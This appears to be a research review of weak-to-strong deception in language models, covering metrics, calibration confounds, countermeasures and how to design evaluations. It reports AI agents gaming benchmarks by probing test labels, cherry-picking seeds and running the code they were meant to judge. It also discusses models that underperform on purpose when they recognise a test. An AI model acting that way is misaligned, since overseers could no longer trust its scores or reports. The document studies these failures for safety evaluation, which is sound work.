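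Osooli and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to supervise one with 8 billion parameters. They trained each model either by imitating preferred responses or by reinforcement learning, which gives four pipelines, and tested every pipeline on two datasets. The results are averages over three seeds. The table also gives the variance of the strong model's confidence.

| Weak supervisor | Strong model | PKU-SafeRLHF: variance | PKU-SafeRLHF: blind-spot deception | HH-RLHF: variance | HH-RLHF: blind-spot deception |
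|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Imitation | Reinforcement learning | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.162 |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 0.088 | 0.457 | 0.050 | 0.073 |

The rank correlation between variance and blind-spot deception was 0.929, where 1 would mean that the eight settings had the same order on both measures. It was still 0.893 without the extreme setting at 0.457, but this is a mild test because a rank correlation already treats an extreme value as just the highest rank. The sample is also small, since the eight settings share two datasets and one pair of base models, and Osooli and colleagues call the result exploratory.

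Part of the correlation may come from how the variance is calculated. The paper says that the weak model labels the data in three rounds, and that the strong model's confidence is measured for whichever response the weak model chose. If the weak model switches its choice, a strong-model confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.1, while one of 0.55 becomes only 0.45. The variance is therefore highest when the strong model is confident and the weak model is uncertain, which are also two of the conditions for blind-spot deception.

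Another reason for caution is that the strong models were only 44% to 53% accurate, making between 2,339 and 2,802 errors on 5,000 test pairs. A model with accuracy close to chance will be confidently wrong about as often as it is confidently right, so its blind-spot deception score will mostly reflect how far its confidences spread from 0.5.

Some published figures are inconsistent with each other. For the extreme setting, Osooli and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.117 for the strong model's confidence across the test set. They also report 898 errors with a confidence below 0.2, which alone would make the standard deviation at least 0.127.

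### Why the datasets disagree

When the strong model is trained with reinforcement learning, the ranking of the two supervisors reverses between the datasets. Osooli and colleagues conclude from this that a supervisor's training affects where it is unsure.

Another of their measures, broad deception, helps explain the reversal. It includes both blind-spot deception and the strong model's confident errors on cases where the supervisor is confidently wrong, so subtracting blind-spot deception leaves only those errors.

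| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Broad deception | Supervisor unsure | Supervisor confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Imitation | 0.045 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement learning | 0.486 | 0.457 | 0.029 |
| HH-RLHF | Imitation | 0.238 | 0.162 | 0.076 |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement learning | 0.300 | 0.073 | 0.227 |

On HH-RLHF, the supervisor trained by reinforcement learning had the lower blind-spot deception but the higher broad deception. About three quarters of the strong model's errors in the broad measure fell where this supervisor was confidently wrong. An overseer would be no more likely to notice those errors, and might be less likely, because nothing would suggest that the cases needed checking. Lower blind-spot deception can therefore mean the supervisor has become more confident in its mistakes.

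The eight settings ranked in exactly the same order by variance as by broad deception, so the variance may be a better warning of confident errors in general than of errors in the supervisor's blind spots. Osooli and colleagues say they have not shown that acting on this warning reduces deception. For instance, they did not use the variance to decide when to stop training or to choose between saved versions of a model.

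### When confidence is a poor guide to knowledge

The deception score and blind-spot deception both treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. That works best if the models are well calibrated, meaning that they are right about 80% of the time when they put 80% on the response they prefer. In an extreme case, a model that guesses at random but always puts 90% on its guess would put 90% on the better response half the time. With a threshold of 0.75, it would appear to "know" half of all cases.

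In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the calibration of reward models from the GPT-2 family on CAI-Harmless, the dataset used in the main deception tests. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Among strong models trained on weak labels, the more capable ones tended to have larger calibration errors.

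If those errors reflect overconfidence, and if the same happens after training on ground truth, too many cases will be counted as known to the stronger models. The strong-known, weak-unknown area would then grow too quickly with capability, and some of the rise in the deception score would be a measurement artifact. However, the error measure does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

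A strong model can also take on its supervisor's calibration. Yao and colleagues prove that, for a choice between two responses, the two models' calibration errors can differ by at most

√(1 − e^(−d))

where d measures the average disagreement between their predictions and is 0 when they agree completely. As the strong model imitates its supervisor more closely, their calibration errors must converge. The limit is loose, since even a small disagreement of d = 0.01 allows a difference of 0.10. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, training for more epochs moved both the accuracy and the calibration of the strong models towards those of the supervisor.

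The training method also affects calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that imitation training gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), training on human preferences can damage calibration even as accuracy improves. In all four of Osooli and colleagues' comparisons, blind-spot deception was higher when the strong model was trained with reinforcement learning. Worse calibration could explain some of that difference.

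Under DPO, the confidences also depend on an arbitrary constant, because Yang and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by 50. They argue that changing the constant is equivalent to changing the threshold for "known", and that their results hold for thresholds from 0.70 to 0.85. That range corresponds to constants from about 39 to 79. But they tested the thresholds in reward modelling and SimPO, not in DPO, where the constant matters.

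Temperature scaling is a common way to improve calibration. An evaluator sets aside some cases with ground truth, divides each model's score differences by a constant called the temperature, and picks the constant that makes the confidences best match the outcomes. With a temperature of 3, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.68, so a case that counted as known becomes unknown. No judgment crosses 0.5, so accuracy and the conflict tax stay the same, but the deception score can change because cases move between areas.

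By the same arithmetic, a countermeasure could lower blind-spot deception without correcting any errors. Osooli and colleagues suggest that future work could penalize widely spread confidence during training. If the penalty did nothing except divide the strong model's score differences by 3, an error would count as confident at τ = 0.25 only if its original confidence had been below 0.04. Blind-spot deception could fall almost to zero while the model ranked every pair as before.

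Evaluators could avoid relying on confidence by training each model on ground truth several times and counting a case as known only if the model gets it right in nearly every run. Ten runs would separate a case the model reliably judges correctly from one it gets right about half the time, however confident it is in any one run. The test would still depend on the chosen cutoff, and ten runs may take too much compute for the largest strong models.

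## Costs and conditions that a full evaluation must cover

Control runs and better measures of knowledge would make Yang and colleagues' results easier to interpret, but the results would still cover only a narrow range of training conditions. A countermeasure that works under these conditions could fail under others. The table lists each limit of the published experiments with a change that would address it.

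| Published experiments | Full evaluation |
|---|---|
| One run per setting | At least five seeds per setting, with the confidence on every test case saved |
| Training on fixed pairs of responses | Online training as well, in which the strong model keeps writing new responses |
| Models no newer than Llama 3.1, with mostly GPT-2 supervisors | Current models, with a supervisor that clearly does better than guessing |
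| Harmlessness, plus a small pilot on honesty | At least two target goals, with thousands of test cases for each |
| Helpfulness labels from ground truth | Helpfulness labels from the same weak supervisor as well |
| Ranking of two given responses | Grading of responses that the strong model writes |

### Training conditions

Online training with lie detectors led models to lies that the detectors missed, while DPO mostly did not. An online version of the implicit conflict test would have the strong model write two responses to each prompt, train it on the preferred ones and repeat. The weak supervisor would judge harmlessness, and a reliable reward model would have to judge helpfulness because the human helpfulness labels do not cover new responses. *When Agents Collude* (2026) describes a related design, in which a weaker model trained for honesty supervises stronger models on their own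 outputs.

Each method should get the same amount of training. Yang and colleagues made three passes through the preference data with DPO but only one with SimPO, so differences between the DPO and SimPO scores may not come from the methods themselves.

The evaluation would be more realistic if one weak supervisor provided both the helpfulness and harmlessness labels. If the strong model loses harmlessness because the harmlessness labels are noisier, it should lose less when both sets are equally noisy. Another control would use ground-truth labels for both goals. Any harmlessness lost there would come from an ordinary trade-off between the goals, because no weak supervisor is involved.

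The choice of models affects how much compute the test takes and what its results mean. The two Qwen models from Wen and colleagues' automated research would be a good place to start, because the gap between them was large, the small one did better than guessing, and each training run took less than two hours. Larger models should follow. Lang and colleagues point out that the weak and strong models in their experiments differed only in size, whereas future models may also differ in reasoning and planning.

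A full evaluation needs more than one dataset per goal. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure. One of these was prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. When the agents optimized for a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method widened the gap by 12% on one and closed only 2% of it on the other.

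The number of runs grows quickly. Comparing one countermeasure with none, using five seeds and four sets of training data, would take 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 runs. The four sets could be weak harmlessness labels alone and the same labels combined with neutral data, reliable helpfulness labels, or weak helpfulness labels. Testing two target goals would double the total to 80 runs, and testing both offline and online training would double it again to 160. At two hours each, the runs would take 320 hours, although online runs would probably take longer. Each additional countermeasure would need another 80 runs, because all comparisons can share the runs without a countermeasure.

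### Grading what the model writes

A strong model might rank two given responses correctly but still write a harmful response of its own, which ranking tests cannot detect. In the electricity example, the model could prefer the safe response to the list of five methods and then describe a sixth method when a user asks.

To count hidden errors in written responses, an evaluator could take these steps:

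1. Have the strong model respond to new prompts, both harmful and harmless.
2. Have a trusted judge, much more capable than the weak supervisor, decide which responses are harmful. People should check a sample of its decisions.
3. For each harmful response, have the weak supervisor compare it with a safe response to the same prompt.
4. Count the error as hidden if the supervisor's confidence in the safe response is below 0.75.
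5. Check whether a strong model trained on ground truth responds safely to that prompt. If it does, a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation for the error.

The trusted judge must be used only for evaluation. If it also supplied training labels, the countermeasure would rely on supervision that a real overseer lacks.

### How many cases and runs

Suppose adding helpfulness data flips 300 test cases from right to wrong, and the deception score is 0.40. If the flips are independent, the standard error of the score is

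√(0.40 × 0.60 / 300) = 0.028

The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √2 times that of a single run, or 0.040. Two scores must therefore differ by about 1.96 × 0.040 = 0.08 to be significantly different at the usual 5% level. A countermeasure that truly lowered the score by 0.08 would pass this test only about half the time. The true reduction would have to be about 0.13 for a 90% chance of passing.

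Smaller effects take far more data to detect. Detecting a drop from 0.40 to 0.35 with 90% probability would take about 2,000 flipped cases in each run. At 300 flips per 4,000 test cases, this would require a test set of about 26,000 cases.

These figures leave out variation between seeds. If its standard deviation were 0.05, two single runs would need to differ by about 0.16. Averaging five seeds on each side would reduce the threshold to about 0.10. More seeds would help less and less, because every run uses the same test cases and shares the error from sampling them.

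Saving the result for every case makes a comparison more sensitive. Suppose there are 120 hidden errors without a countermeasure and 90 with it. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the difference of 30 would be about 2.1 standard errors. But if 75 errors appear in both runs, the countermeasure removed 45 and introduced 15. The standard error of the difference is then √(45 + 15) = 7.7, so the difference is 3.9 standard errors. This comparison covers only one pair of runs, so the evaluator would still have to repeat it across seeds.

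### What to report

Each countermeasure needs the same set of measurements:

- harmlessness and helpfulness, both on new response pairs and in written responses;
- the number of hidden errors and the number of test cases, alongside any deception score;
- how often the model refuses harmless requests;
- label coverage, meaning how many training pairs on each topic still teach harmlessness, including topics the supervisor cannot judge;
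- compute, including labelling, tuning and failed attempts;
- every use of ground truth, including labels used to choose a threshold or an intermediate model.

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model refuse too many harmless requests, so that gains from refusing more would not count. When their agents optimized for HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the methods that failed this check closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29% for the methods that passed. Some rejected models complied with as few as 6% of harmless requests.

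An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports on methods for reducing deception, in which a model under pressure from a user states something it privately knows to be false. Automated research agents proposed 163 methods for Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. The best one closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmarks it was optimized for. In wider tests, it also reduced deception on a new benchmark and in a model 4.5 times as large.

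Audits gave a less impressive result. In each one, another AI model invented a scenario and questioned the model over three turns, and a judge scored the worst behaviour from 1 (best) to 10. The average score fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, which is 28% of the way to 1. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking did just as well, with a score of 5.4. One near the bottom slightly improved the benchmark scores but worsened the audit score to 8.1.

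Chen and colleagues also checked whether the methods damaged general abilities. Instruction-following fell by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the ten failures, including deception. The check used only 200 prompts and could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so all five methods passed. Ruling out a loss of five points would require a larger test.

None of these experiments used a weak supervisor or a conflicting goal, so the 82% can't be compared with a change in the deception score. But no one has tested a countermeasure to weak-to-strong deception this broadly. The next table shows which outcomes researchers have measured. "Not measured" includes unpublished results.

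| Countermeasure | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Hidden errors | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence filter | Not measured | Not measured | Deception score did not clearly fall | Not measured |
| Down-weighting in reward modelling | Not measured | Not measured | Limited effect on deception score | Not measured |
| Weighted DPO | Improved | Improved | Not measured | Not measured |
| Intermediate model | Improved | Not measured | Lower deception score | Not measured |
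| Weak-model ensemble, auxiliary confidence loss or P(IK) labels | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Supervisor trained with debates | All models near chance | All models near chance | Not measured | Not measured |
| EM Posterior | Not measured | No clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Lie detector (SOLiD) | Not measured | Not measured | Undetected lies only | Not measured |
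| GAPO | Improved | Improved | Not measured | Noted only for harmlessness-only training |

Nobody has published a count of errors in the strong-known, weak-unknown area for any of these methods. The resources each method needs are easier to list, although nobody has compared them on the same models and hardware. The last column leaves out the ground truth used to train the weak supervisor, which every method needs.

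| Countermeasure | Label coverage | Extra compute | Extra ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence filter | Only pairs the supervisor knows | None | A label for every weakly labelled pair |
| Down-weighting, including weighted DPO | All pairs, but doubtful ones count less | Almost none | None |
| Intermediate model | All pairs, with new labels | One more model to train for each candidate | None for training, some for choosing a candidate |
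| Weak-model ensemble | All questions | Up to five weak models to train and run | None, but the strong model reuses the supervisors' data |
| Supervisor trained with debates | All questions | Twelve arguments per question and four supervisors | None |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | All questions | Almost none | None |
| P(IK) labels | All questions, some with the strong model's own answers | A classifier | Labelled questions from another dataset |
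| EM Posterior | All pairs, with corrected labels | Several queries per pair and repeated retraining | None |
| Lie detector (SOLiD) | All pairs | Recording activations and training a detector | Labels for the detector and for every flagged response |
| GAPO | Not measured with weak labels | A separate gradient for each goal | Not measured with weak labels |

The intermediate model is the only method with both a lower deception score and better harmlessness, and it needs little extra ground truth. Its effect on helpfulness is still unknown, and measuring it would be the most useful first step.

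### Untouched test data

Even a careful set of measurements becomes unreliable if researchers use the test data to improve their method. Wen and colleagues' AI agents, which could check their test scores without limit, found several ways to raise performance gap recovered (PGR) without better weak-to-strong training:

- They tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next one.
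- They changed the prediction for one test case and watched whether PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. They did this for the five cases they were least sure about.
- They found patterns in the data. The most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, and some models' code was correct more often than others'.
- They ran the code they were supposed to judge, which made both the weak supervisor and the strong model unnecessary.

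Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these exploits. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the exploits only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Harder test questions did not expose the shortcuts, because the same patterns held there. Wen and colleagues concluded that methods found in this way need testing on entirely separate datasets.

People can pick the best score from several seeds without meaning to cheat. Suppose a countermeasure has no effect, but the deception score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest score from ten seeds will be about 0.08 below the average, which could pass for a real improvement. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 26 of the 39 confirmed cheating attempts consisted of rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score.

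Chen and colleagues hid the held-out benchmark from their agents and required them to describe each method before learning its result. The researchers used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so their final test was the audits, which had played no part in the choice. For weak-to-strong deception, an evaluator could likewise tune each countermeasure on one dataset, then fix the method, seeds and confidence thresholds. A separate group could then score the models once on prompts from a different source.

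### Replicating the experiment

Extra seeds do not reveal bugs in the code, because every run shares the same bugs. In an influential 2024 paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models better at convincing people but no more accurate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), attribute much of this result to bugs.

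Chandna and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They found that the code had cut the stories to 482 tokens, less than an eighth of what the model could read. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to determine the answer. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could reward persuasive arguments but could not check them. When they reran the original code, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

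In a follow-up experiment, both models received the full story, and Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2 and reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model had finished at about 50%. When the new model and prompt were used with the story cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the original model or prompt must also have contributed to the decline in accuracy.

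Each run of this replication needed eight large GPUs for about three days, and Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the original settings. They did not repeat the evaluation with people or retrain the programming models. The original researchers defend their setup in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say shortened inputs are common in practice, and that withholding the story simulates people who have no time to check a long text.

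That defence is reasonable for the reward model, which acts as a weak supervisor, but it does not justify hiding the story from the model being trained. If neither model can work out the answer, a wrong answer is little evidence of how a model behaves when it knows more than its supervisor.

Yang and colleagues released their code and data, so others could check their experiment for similar problems. One possible problem is their 512-token limit on inputs. Researchers replicating the experiment should count how many helpfulness conversations exceeded this limit and find out whether the code shortened or dropped them. They should also read a sample of the flipped cases, since a pair with its ending cut off could look like a failure of harmlessness.

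### Models that underperform on purpose

A countermeasure could correct the effects of noisy labels and still do nothing about a model that deliberately performs badly where its supervisor cannot tell. To test a countermeasure against such deception, researchers need models that they know behave this way.

Evaluators could start with a strong model that judges harmlessness well and record which cases it gets right. They would then train one copy to prefer harmful responses on 300 of these cases, all unknown to the weak supervisor, and a second copy to make 300 errors at random. A useful metric should clearly distinguish the two copies. If a countermeasure reduced hidden errors in ordinary strong models but left nearly all 300 in the first copy, it would probably protect against noisy labels and not against deliberate failure.

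Models deliberately trained to underperform would also test the definition of "known", which assumes that a strong model trained on ground truth shows what it can do. If the model underperforms during that check, its failures will look like ignorance and drop out of the strong-known, weak-unknown area. The deception score could then be low because the model hid its ability well. Researchers can check for this by comparing the result with the record they made before training the model to fail.

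*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that training models to imitate a weaker model, followed by reinforcement learning, can reliably restore the performance of models built to underperform, provided they cannot distinguish training from deployment. An evaluation of countermeasures should therefore include prompts that resemble ordinary use and check whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In their audits of larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more likely to say it was being tested, but this check detects only awareness that the model puts into words. Tests on purpose-built models are also limited, because a habit that researchers have just trained into a model may be easier to remove than one it developed during ordinary training.
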